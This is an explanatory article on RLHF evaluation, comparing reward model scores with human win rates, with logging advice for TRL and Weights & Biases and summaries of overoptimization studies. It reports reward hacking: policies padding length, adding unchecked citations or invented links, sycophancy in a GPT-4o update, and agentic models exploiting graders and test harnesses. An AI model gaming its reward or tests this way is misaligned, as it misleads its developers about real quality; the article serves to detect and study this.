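# Comparing reward model scores with human win rates across reinforcement learning runs

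## What a reward model score and a human win rate measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's choices between pairs of answers, because nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary. Developers collect these choices, fit a reward model that predicts them, and train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is quick to compute, and the training program can record it at every step. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers collect it at only a few points, often as a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model's answer to a fixed opponent's answer to the same prompt.

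The reward model score and the human win rate usually rise together early in training. With more training, the score can keep rising after human judgement of the answers has stopped improving or begun to fall, which is usually called overoptimization. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a recurring pattern in which training appears to be going well but the gains do not carry over to real use. Anyone who picks a model by its reward score alone may therefore get one that people like less than an earlier version of the same model.

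### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers written by people. This model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks actions. Here the rule is the language model and the action is its answer to a prompt.

The developers next sample two answers to the same prompt, show both to a rater, and record which one the rater prefers. Many thousands of these pairs make up the preference dataset. The reward model is normally a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next word. Training on the pairs adjusts the whole network until the preferred answers tend to score above the rejected ones.

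Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Most developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. For a prompt x and an answer y, the training then maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

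where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy produces y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the starting policy would almost never have written pays the most. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it holds the answers near the kind that the reward model saw in its own training.

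The score r is a proxy score, because it stands in for a judgement that the developers cannot afford to collect for every answer. Some developers get their proxy score from a judge model, a language model that grades answers against a written rubric, and the same reasoning applies. The proxy is checked against a reference judgement, which comes from human raters or a stand-in for them.

### Why only differences between scores carry meaning

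The usual training objective for a reward model goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) notes. For two answers A and B to one prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. This loss is large for a pair when the reward model scores the rejected answer well above the preferred one.

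The formula uses only the difference r(A) − r(B). Adding 10 to every score would leave the predicted preferences and the loss unchanged, so the data do not determine a zero point. The zero point can even differ between prompts, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. A reward model could add 3 points to every answer to a cooking prompt and fit the data equally well.

A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and it means little that one run reached 4.2 while another, under a different reward model, reached 2.9. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also rescaled the scores, because the size of a difference translates into a probability only if the reward model is well calibrated, and theirs were not. When one reward model scores two policies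 on the same prompts, the difference in mean score is usable because the arbitrary offsets cancel.

Even if the reward model has no error, the mean score can rise while the predicted win rate is below half, because large margins raise the mean but a win rate counts each comparison once. Suppose that a new checkpoint gains 4 points on one prompt in ten and loses 0.3 on each of the others. Its mean score rises by 0.13. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it has a 98% chance of winning on the first kind of prompt and about 43% on the rest, for an overall win rate of 48%.

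The score also doesn't indicate how reliable it is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* lists this as one weakness of the standard design, in which the model outputs a single number that doesn't account for uncertainty about what people prefer. An answer unlike anything in the preference data can receive the same 3.0 as an ordinary one.

### What a win rate depends on

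A win rate of 50% means that raters choose the policy's answers as often as the opponent's. The opponent may be the starting policy, another company's model, or a set of answers written by people, and the choice affects how clearly win rates separate checkpoints. Two checkpoints with quality 1 and 2 on the Bradley-Terry scale win 38% and 62% of comparisons against an opponent at 1.5, a difference that a modest number of ratings would reveal. Against an opponent at 5, the same checkpoints win 2% and 5%, which hardly separates them.

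Human preferences do not always fit on one scale. In OpenAI's earliest work on summarisation, raters preferred the trained models' summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. Reporting only the first comparison would have overstated the models' quality.

A win rate also depends on who is judging and what they notice. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model agree with nearly anything users told it. The update had looked good on offline benchmarks, and users in the trial preferred it. Some expert testers had said that it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days. The win rate in that trial accurately measured what people chose, but not everything that OpenAI wanted from the model.

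Human ratings are expensive, so researchers sometimes replace them with a gold score from a stronger model that substitutes for the human judge and isn't used to compute the training reward. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "true" preferences, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels.

### Distance from the starting policy

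Researchers often compare runs by their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy rather than by training steps, because one run may change its policy more in a hundred steps than another does in a thousand. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over answers that the current policy writes, and the ratio is the same one that appears in the penalty. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy identical to the starting policy has a divergence of zero. If a policy writes only answers from a set that had a total probability of one tenth under the starting policy, and keeps their relative frequencies, its divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

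Best-of-n sampling optimises against the proxy without any training. It draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The standard formula for its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues used. They found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar gain, and concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between the two methods. KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, and a policy can change a great deal in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

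### Choosing a run and choosing a checkpoint

A run is one logged training job, and a checkpoint is the state of the policy, saved at intervals during the run. Developers usually launch several runs. They may try three values of β with four seeds each (a seed is the random starting number of a run) and chart the resulting twelve runs together as a run set. Weights & Biases' *edit a report*, a documentation page for one experiment-tracking product, explains how to group runs by configuration and how to freeze a run set, so that runs added later do not alter a chart that someone has already drawn conclusions from.

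Comparing reward model scores with human win rates helps decide which run to keep and which checkpoint of that run to use. For example, run A might finish with a proxy score 3.0 above the starting policy and a win rate of 54%, after reaching 2.1 and 63% at step 400. Run B might finish at 2.2 and 60%. The final checkpoint of A has the highest proxy score, but A is the better run by win rate only if its step 400 checkpoint was saved and tested. If only the final checkpoints exist, B has the higher win rate and is the one to keep.

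When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, a stronger penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run earlier. They warned that this result could depend on the training settings. Where it holds, choosing between runs with different penalty strengths is much the same as choosing between checkpoints of a single run.

### Why the scores come apart

Lambert's textbook distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns higher proxy scores on new prompts as well as old ones. Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model will therefore not expose overoptimization.

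Gao and colleagues discuss the causes under the heading of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The simplest cause is noise. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. If one samples 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, its expected proxy score is about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, but its expected true quality is only about 1.8 above. The other half of the apparent gain comes from the error, because picking the top score favours answers with large positive errors as well as good answers. In general, the share of the gain that is real is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

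Noise of this kind makes the proxy score too high, but it cannot make quality fall, because if half of the proxy's gain is real, quality still rises as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall and concluded that the decline must have come from either less regular errors or another cause altogether.

A reward model's scores can rise while the win rate barely changes if its errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a theoretical paper on RLHF, proves that with such errors some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with no more real value than the starting policy, despite a KL penalty. For example, suppose a reward model scores one answer 1,000 points too high, and the starting policy gives that answer one time in a million. A policy that gives it 1% of the time, and otherwise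 behaves as before, raises its mean score by 10 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats from the starting policy. Raters would see the answer in about one comparison out of a hundred, so the win rate would barely change. The paper also shows that with light-tailed errors, the best policies reach arbitrarily high real value as the penalty loosens. Whether a given reward model's errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed has to be tested empirically.

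A second problem is that the reward model can give inaccurate scores to answers unlike those in its training data. Suppose that the summaries in the preference pairs run from 20 to 40 words, and that within this range the longer ones cover more of the text and raters prefer them. The reward model learns to score longer summaries higher, and its training data contains no 200-word summaries that would teach it to score them lower. Training the policy to raise its score then moves its summaries towards 200 words, where extra length no longer improves quality or even reduces it. Gao and colleagues expected failures of this type to be the main reason for the decline in their gold scores. They had also seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

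Reward model scores and human win rates can also diverge well within the training distribution, if a feature correlates with quality without causing it. For example, careful writers check their facts and also tend to cite sources. Raters reward the accuracy, but the reward model may give higher scores for the citations, which are easier to detect. A policy can then add citations without checking any facts. Gao and colleagues point out that length can work the same way, since informative answers are often long but padding an answer does not make it informative. They expected the effect to resemble noise, with some of the optimisation going into a feature that does not improve quality.

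They also mentioned that a policy might actively manipulate the proxy. They thought their own models were too weak to do this and advised caution in extending their results to stronger ones. Lambert notes that models now being trained on coding and agentic tasks do exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

### An early measurement with human raters

Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judges. Two years earlier, in 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had measured the divergence with real people. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* describes the project, in which language models learned to summarise posts from the social network Reddit. About 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the policies against it. The researchers measured win rates against the summary each post's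 author had written. A model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of comparisons after training on human feedback, while a supervised model about ten times its size won 43%.

The team then tested how far they could optimize policies against the reward model before its scores became useless. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained policies with different values of β, so that some stayed close to the starting policy and others moved far from it. For each policy, they compared how often the reward model predicted that people would prefer the policy's summaries to the reference summaries with how often people actually did.

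People's preference for the summaries rose under light optimisation. Under stronger optimisation, it fell behind the reward model's predictions and then declined, until the two were negatively correlated. The team published samples from a policy at a KL divergence of 250 nats. OpenAI's account includes a summary produced under strong optimisation, for a post by a 28-year-old man who asks whether he is too old to start gymnastics. The summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ends in abuse. It still contains much of the post's content, which may partly explain why it scored well.

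According to OpenAI, the best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries. Up to that level, the reward model was scoring the kind of text people had written. Above it, there were few human examples to compare with, and the summaries got worse as predicted reward rose. This fits the explanation that the reward model scores unfamiliar answers less reliably, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

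Other tests in the project show how well a reward model can perform beforehand. On news summaries, which it had not trained on, the largest reward model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, and raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. But when people edited summaries to make them better and shorter, the model favoured the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. The policies likewise tended to write summaries up to the maximum length. Raters also liked longer summaries, so this partly reflected their preferences. Controlling for length lowered the larger policy's win rate from about 70% to 65%.

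The team also tracked ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. It agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from the models trained with human feedback. How often an automatic score agrees with people therefore depends on the answers being scored, which change with training.

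The experiment covered one task, with an early reward model and policies that were tiny by present standards. Each point on its curve was a separate training run with its own β, so the curve compares different runs rather than tracking one run over time. The experiment remains valuable because people made the reference judgements. Most later work, including the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold scores, uses a model for this.

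### Joint patterns of the two scores

If the proxy score and the reference judgement both rise during a run, the policy is improving, though perhaps by less than its score suggests. To check this, the Bradley-Terry formula can be used to convert the difference in proxy score on each prompt into a predicted win rate, which can then be compared with the observed one. If the predicted win rate is 80% and the human win rate is 62%, part of the gain in score has come from something that raters do not value.

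The proxy can also rise while the reference stays flat. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar case from training on medical and scientific questions, with a weak judge model providing the reward. The training reward rose sharply, while the reward from a reference panel improved much less and then levelled off. The reward model may not be to blame for a flat win rate, because the policy may already be winning nearly every comparison, or there may be too few ratings to detect a modest gain.

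Finally, the proxy can rise while the reference falls, which leaves the last checkpoint worse than an earlier one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found this in two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on the reward model alone steadily raised its score, while results on the benchmarks for the two tasks, MindEval and EQ-Bench, began to get worse. Neither benchmark is a win rate from human raters, so the size of the drop in human preference is unknown. A single run can go through all of these patterns in turn, which a table of final scores would not show.

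## What to log so that runs can be compared

A developer needs both the proxy score and the win rate at many checkpoints of every run to find where they diverge. Raters often judge the answers only after the run has ended, so the developer has to save the answers and the settings that produced them. Most of this is easy to record during training, and some of it can't be recovered afterwards.

### What each run should record

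TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, logs much of the data needed to compare runs. It has separate trainers for PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the others in the group. The names below come from the trainers' documentation pages, *PPO Trainer* and *GRPO Trainer*.

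| Quantity | PPO trainer | GRPO trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proxy score | `objective/scores` | `reward/{reward_func_name}/mean` |
| Score minus KL penalty | `objective/rlhf_reward` | none |
| KL from the starting policy | `objective/kl` | `kl`, only if `beta` is not zero |
| Answer length | none | `completions/mean_length` |
| Truncated answers | `val/num_eos_tokens`, a count of end markers | `completions/clipped_ratio` |
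| Entropy | `objective/entropy`, summed over each answer | `entropy`, averaged over tokens |
| The answers themselves | 10 rounds of samples per run | `log_completions`, off by default |

In the training formula R = r − β log(π/π₀), `objective/scores` is the average of r and `objective/rlhf_reward` is the average of R. Comparing runs requires r, because R also depends on β. Suppose two policies both score 3.0 and have a KL divergence of 20 nats from the starting policy. If one trained with β = 0.05 and the other with β = 0.1, their average values of R are 2.0 and 1.0, although the reward model rates them equally. The GRPO trainer's overall `reward` has a similar problem because it adds up all the reward functions in use. If the developer also rewards correct formatting, only the per-function mean gives the reward model's score separately.

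The GRPO trainer sets `beta` to zero by default, which Hugging Face describes as common practice. With that setting it logs no KL, so a developer who wants to know how far the policy has moved must compute the KL separately. The PPO trainer logs both `objective/kl` and `policy/approxkl_avg`, which are easy to confuse. `policy/approxkl_avg` measures the change from one update to the next, so it can stay tiny while the policy drifts a long way over many updates.

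Answer length and truncation help explain a rise in score. If the share of truncated answers is growing, the mean length understates how long the answers would be without the length cap. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a sharp fall suggests that the policy is producing a narrower range of answers. The two trainers' entropy figures can't be compared on one chart because the PPO figure is a sum over the answer, so it roughly doubles when answers double in length.

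The policy's answers are the most important thing to log, because a developer can score them again with another reward model or show them to raters. At each evaluation, every run should answer the same few hundred prompts, and the log should keep the full text of each answer with identifiers for the run, step, prompt and answer. Twelve runs that each answer 500 prompts at 50 steps produce 300,000 answers, or about 600 megabytes at 2 kilobytes each. Saving the weights that often would take nearly 10 terabytes for a policy with 8 billion parameters. By default, TRL logs metrics every 10 steps but saves weights only every 500, so a chart can show a peak at step 700 even though no weights were saved at that step.

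The run's configuration should include the exact reward model version, the starting policy, the prompt set, the sampling temperature, the length cap and the seed. Defaults differ even within TRL. The PPO trainer samples at temperature 0.7 with a cap of 53 tokens, and the GRPO trainer samples at 1.0 with a cap of 256. Both use seed 42 unless the developer changes it, so repeat runs with the default seed will understate how much results vary by chance.

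### Grouping the runs

Weights & Biases (W&B) can group a run set by any configuration value, such as `config.beta`. It does not support grouping by tag, since a run can have several tags, and W&B recommends adding a configuration value instead. If twelve runs cover three values of β with four seeds each, grouping by β gives three lines, each representing four runs. The seed should have its own configuration key but should not be used for grouping. If the runs used different reward models, they should also be grouped by reward model version.

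If the same runs were not grouped, two of them would be missing from the chart, because a W&B line plot shows only the first 10 runs or groups by default. It also helps to keep all the runs in one project. W&B can plot time series from several projects together, but it can't make a scatter plot of summary metrics that exist only in another project, and a comparison will probably need a scatter plot of final proxy score against win rate. Filtering out crashed runs makes a chart tidier but may remove the runs in which training went most wrong.

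### Putting proxy scores on a common footing

Reward models learn only differences between scores, so two of them can rank answers the same way and still assign very different numbers. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on the same preference data, with four seeds for each size. The four models with 2.8 billion parameters had almost the same accuracy on validation pairs (66.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points), but their mean scores averaged 0.9 with a standard deviation of 2.4. For the models with 6.9 billion parameters, the mean score averaged 4.8. Retraining a reward model with a new seed can therefore shift its scores by more than many runs gain in training.

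The repair uses the saved answers:

1. Collect answers to one fixed set of prompts from the starting policy and from each checkpoint of each run, with the same sampling settings.
2. Score all the answers with every reward model in the comparison, including those that a given run did not train against.
3. For each reward model, subtract its mean score for the starting policy's answers.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of that reward model's scores on one fixed set of answers, such as the starting policy's.

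Suppose run A trained against reward model 1 and finished with a logged score of 4.2, while run B trained against reward model 2 and finished at 2.9. On the logs alone, A is ahead. Scoring both runs with both models gives:

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, mean | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Starting policy, standard deviation | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Run A, mean | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Run B, mean | 4.8 | 2.9 |
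| Run A, normalised | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Run B, normalised | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Run B now leads under both models. Its score of 3.0 under reward model 2 may be inflated, because B trained against that model and could have learned to exploit that model's errors. B's lead under reward model 1 is stronger evidence, because A trained against that one. If each run had won only under its own reward model, the scores could not have been used to rank them.

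The divisor used to normalise scores must be computed from a fixed set of answers. If it were computed from each checkpoint's own answers, a policy that had collapsed onto one kind of answer would have a small spread of scores and therefore a large normalised score. Score offsets between prompts can also distort the divisor, because they widen the spread even when the answers don't differ in quality. Sampling several answers to each prompt from the starting policy and measuring the spread within each prompt avoids this.

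Normalised scores still don't measure quality. One standard deviation under reward model 1 may not represent the same improvement as one under reward model 2, so each model's scores should have a separate panel. The raw scores are also worth logging, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses them to predict win rates.

### Estimating KL from samples

The KL divergence is an average over every answer that the policy could write, so training programs estimate it from a sample. The policy writes an answer, and the program computes the probability of each token under the current policy, π, and under the starting policy, π₀. TRL's PPO trainer offers two estimators, k1 (the default) and k3:

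k1 = log(π/π₀)

k3 = π₀/π − 1 − log(π₀/π)

The program sums these terms over the tokens of each answer, then averages the totals over many answers. Both estimators have the same expected value, because π₀/π averages exactly 1 over tokens drawn from the current policy. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 under the starting policy and 0.5 each under the current policy. For the first token, k1 is 0.69 and k3 is 0.19. For the second, k1 is −0.41 and k3 is 0.09. Each token comes up half the time, so both estimators average 0.14 nats, which is the true KL divergence.

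In this example k3 varies less from token to token, and it can never be negative, so a negative k3 average points to a mistake or to later processing. A slightly negative k1 average early in a run is ordinary sampling noise. But k3 can become erratic when a token that was common under the starting policy becomes very rare under the current one. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001, k3 is about 493 when that token is sampled, and one such token can dominate a batch.

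Two KL values are comparable only if both are totals per answer or both are averages per token. An average of 0.1 nats per token is a total of 20 nats for a 200-token answer. The probabilities used to compute the KL must also match those of the policy that sampled the answers. Huang and colleagues switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it gives the same answer a different probability on each pass and makes the KL unreliable. Hugging Face warns that when a separate, faster program generates the answers, its probabilities can also differ slightly from the trainer's.

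### Choosing the horizontal axis

Runs are usually plotted against the training step, which is the right axis for locating a checkpoint or judging how long to train. It is misleading for comparing runs that differ in learning rate or batch size. In W&B, it can be misleading even when runs have identical training settings. The *Line plot reference* defines the default step as a counter that goes up with each logging call, so a run that logs twice per update reaches step 1,000 after 500 updates.

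Plotting against KL shows how much each run gained at a given distance from the starting policy. The runs need a common starting policy, since otherwise their KL values are distances from different policies. Gao and colleagues found that KL also doesn't work for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Longer answers tend to have higher KL simply because they have more tokens. KL can fall during a run, so the line should join the checkpoints in training order, even where it goes backward.

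Gao and colleagues used the square root of KL as the horizontal axis. For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change in probabilities. If a policy moves from a 50/50 choice between two answers to 60/40, its KL is 0.020 nats, and at 70/30 it is 0.082, about four times as much for twice the shift. The square root grows roughly in proportion to the shift, and it gives more room to the start of training, where scores often change fastest. On an axis that runs to 100 nats, the first 4 nats take up 4% of the width without the square root and 20% with it. But the square root also squeezes the later part of the run, so a long, slow decline can look sudden. Any negative KL estimate also disappears from the chart, because it has no real square root.

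With the proxy score as the horizontal axis, the chart shows how much the reference judgement improved as the proxy rose. This works best when all the runs share a reward model. A run that stopped early ends further to the left and may look safe only because it had little optimisation. If the proxy levels off while the reference keeps falling, the later checkpoints form a vertical line that is hard to read without step labels. The diagonal can also mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fitted one set of ratings to the training judge's choices and another to a gold evaluator's. They caution that a point on the diagonal has equal ratings on two separate scales, which does not mean the judges agree.

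A good default is to plot the reference judgement against both step and KL. According to W&B's *Line plots overview*, KL can be the horizontal axis only if the program logs it in the same call as the value on the vertical axis. When win rates arrive weeks later, each new log entry should therefore include the checkpoint's step, KL and proxy score along with its win rate.

### How smoothing and averaging hide a peak

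Smoothing makes the trend in noisy training metrics easier to see, but it also flattens the peaks that people look for when checking for overoptimization. Suppose a run's win rate at five checkpoints is 50%, 56%, 62%, 56% and 50%. An exponential moving average with a weight of 0.8 gives 50%, 53%, 57%, 57% and 55%, which shrinks the 12-point fall after the peak to about 2 points. W&B's *Smooth line plots* advises comparing the smoothed line with the raw data, which W&B draws faintly behind it unless the user turns this off.

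Even without smoothing, a chart may leave points out. According to W&B's *Point aggregation*, full fidelity mode divides the horizontal axis into buckets and draws the line through the last value in each. A brief peak inside a bucket then appears only in the shading between minimum and maximum, which is off by default. The other mode plots 1,500 randomly chosen points and can miss a spike entirely. W&B's documentation is inconsistent about which mode is the default, so it is worth checking the chart's settings. The safest source for calculations is the complete history, which the `scan_history` function returns.

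Averaging over seeds can erase a peak that every run has. In this invented example, each run reaches 65% at a different step:

| Step | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65% | 55% | 50% | 57% |
| 400 | 55% | 65% | 55% | 58% |
| 600 | 50% | 55% | 65% | 57% |

The mean win rate is almost flat and never goes above 58%, but seed 1's win rate is 15 points higher at step 200 than at step 600. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that training longer makes little difference. Drawing each seed as a thin line behind the mean prevents this mistake.

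### What a reproduction of the summarisation work found

Huang and colleagues built their reward models as part of an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation project. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and described more than 20 implementation details that the original paper had left out or mentioned only briefly. Several of these details changed the logged scores.

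Following OpenAI, they shifted each reward model's output so that the human-written reference summaries had an average score of zero. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's mean score to zero, so a score of 1 means something different in the two projects.

How unfinished answers were scored also mattered. The reward model learns a score only at the marker that ends an answer, and a summary cut off by the length cap lacks that marker. Huang and colleagues gave these summaries a fixed score of −1, as they suspected OpenAI had done. Whether −1 is a low score depends on where the reward model's scale puts zero. In one of their examples, a reward model scored a supervised model's summary at −3.4 and the human-written one at −1.7, so an unfinished summary at −1 would have scored higher than both. TRL's option instead subtracts a penalty from the answer's own score, which lowers the score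 wherever zero lies. With either method, the average score depends partly on how many answers were finished.

They also tested reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Policies trained with it wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but did about as well as the others at equal lengths. Without a record of summary length, the whitened runs would have looked worse, with nothing to explain why. Other details hardly mattered. For example, moving the padding from one side of the prompt to the other changed one reward model's average score by about 0.0005.

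When the work was repeated with four seeds, two runs at the smallest model size moved about 50 and 85 nats from the starting policy and earned higher rewards, even after the KL penalty. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best of the largest models. One of the two policies had begun to omit the spaces between words. Hugging Face advises PPO users that `objective/rlhf_reward` should keep rising if training is working. This is a reasonable check for bugs, but the two failed runs would have passed it.

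Huang and colleagues also trained a new supervised model and a new reward model for each seed, so these runs do not isolate the effect of chance in reinforcement learning. The smallest reward models were already weak, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. Still, the researchers could easily have missed the failure if they had run a single seed, and averaging over the four seeds would have made it harder to see.

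### Gaps in a recent set of records

Raychev and colleagues trained policies for creative writing against judge models of various sizes and rated the policies every 10 steps. They published a detailed account of what their records lacked. They could keep their rankings because they still had the win and loss records behind the ratings, but they had to drop several other conclusions.

The KL values had been smoothed before export, at least in the experiment that varied the strength of regularisation. Some were negative, although the estimator in the released code cannot produce a negative value. The smoothing used a Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a curve to neighbouring points and can overshoot. A five-point version turns the readings 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 into −0.09 at the middle reading. The exports also had no checkpoint identifiers, so the researchers matched 752 of them to checkpoints by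 finding identical gold ratings. They kept the negative values visible but declined to say how much quality improves for a given amount of KL, or how much KL is safe.

The records of run settings were also incomplete. The original description gives length caps of 512 tokens for prompts and 2,048 for answers, while the surviving launch script has 500 and 1,500. The researchers could not recover the final settings for every run, so they treat the caps as nominal. Some policies may have been allowed longer answers than others.

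Missing identifiers for prompts and answers caused more serious problems. The researchers tried to measure how often the training judge and the gold evaluator agreed on individual pairs of answers, but they could match the two sets of verdicts only by checkpoint and row order, so they do not rely on the resulting percentages. The missing identifiers are also why their error intervals treat every comparison as independent. Many comparisons share a prompt, so the intervals may be too narrow.

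Each condition also had only one training run, so the intervals cover uncertainty in the recorded comparisons but not variation between seeds. Better logging could not have fixed this, because measuring that variation requires more runs.

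## Whose judgement to use as the reference

A developer who has saved the answers from every checkpoint still has to decide whose judgement to compare with the proxy score. The table lists four choices, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Reference | What it can reveal | What it can miss | How to validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reward model, trained on held-out data | Gains that depend on quirks of the first model's training pairs | Errors present in both parts of the data | Accuracy on fresh pairs that people have labelled |
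| Larger gold reward model | Errors due to the proxy's small size or scarce data | Tastes built into its own training data | Agreement with people, and with models from other families |
| Judge model from another family | Faults that a strong language model notices when it reads the answer | Errors that language models share, and text written to sway a judge | Agreement with raters who do not know which checkpoint wrote the answer |
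| Human raters | Answers that people do not want | Errors that people can't spot in the time they have | Tasks with known answers, and experts with no time limit |

### A reward model trained on held-out data

The cheapest reference is a second reward model trained on preference data that the developer already has. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) split Anthropic's preference comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. Policies were then trained against one model and scored with both. The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave the policy a higher mean score than the held-out model did.

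The test works because the two models learned from different comparisons. Suppose many of the preferred answers in one half of the data happen to open with a compliment. The reward model trained on that half may reward compliments, and the policy will learn to add them. The other half lacks this pattern, so the model trained on it won't learn to reward compliments, and its score won't rise with the first model's. Bai and colleagues ran the test with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found the larger ones more robust.

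The developer must normalise the two models' scores before interpreting a gap between them, as with any two reward models. A held-out model trained on little data will be inaccurate, and its score may rise more slowly than the proxy's from the start of the run. The clearest warning is when the held-out score levels off or falls partway through the run while the proxy's keeps rising.

If no gap appears, the policy may still be exploiting an error that both models share. The same crowdworkers labelled both halves of Anthropic's data, and Bai and colleagues noticed that these workers often preferred answers with broken web links. Both halves would contain that preference, so a policy that invented links could raise both scores. The researchers called their experiments inconclusive for this reason. When they asked crowdworkers to compare checkpoints from another run, the workers' ratings did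 not match the improvement the reward model had predicted.

### A larger gold reward model

A larger reward model, or one trained on more data, can catch a small proxy's errors. Researchers still build experiments around a gold model, as Gao and colleagues did. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of the same size. Their gold score was the average of the scores from two Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, one built on Qwen3-8B and the other on Llama-3.1-8B. During reinforcement learning, the proxy score rose steadily while the gold score levelled off.

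An experiment like this defines quality by the gold score, but in an ordinary training run that score is only another model's estimate, which the developer has to check. Wang and colleagues compared their gold score with other models' judgements on 444 pairs of answers. The two gold models, both from the Skywork series, agreed with each other on 91.4% of the pairs. Two Gemma 4 judges agreed with the combined gold score on 85.4% and 86.4%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with it on 87.0% of the pairs that it decided. The higher agreement between the Skywork models could reflect shared biases, although errors by the judges would also lower the other figures. A developer would still need human labels to find out whether people agree with any of these models.

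A gold score is a fair reference only if it is not used in training. In some runs, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random share of answers, to discourage exploitation. They compared those runs by win rate under the Gemma 4 judges, because the policies had learned partly from the gold score. Using a gold score to choose a checkpoint also makes it a less fair reference, but the effect is much weaker, because a developer chooses among a few dozen checkpoints while a training run optimises over many thousands of answers.

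### A judge model in place of raters

A judge model needs no preference data or training. Given a prompt and two answers, it picks the better one, so it can produce a win rate directly. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested whether such judges could replace crowdworkers in both training and evaluation. They created 13 simulated raters by giving different prompts to several OpenAI models. For the training data, they also flipped 25% of the choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. The simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for another human rater. A thousand comparisons cost $12 with simulated raters and $300 with human ones.

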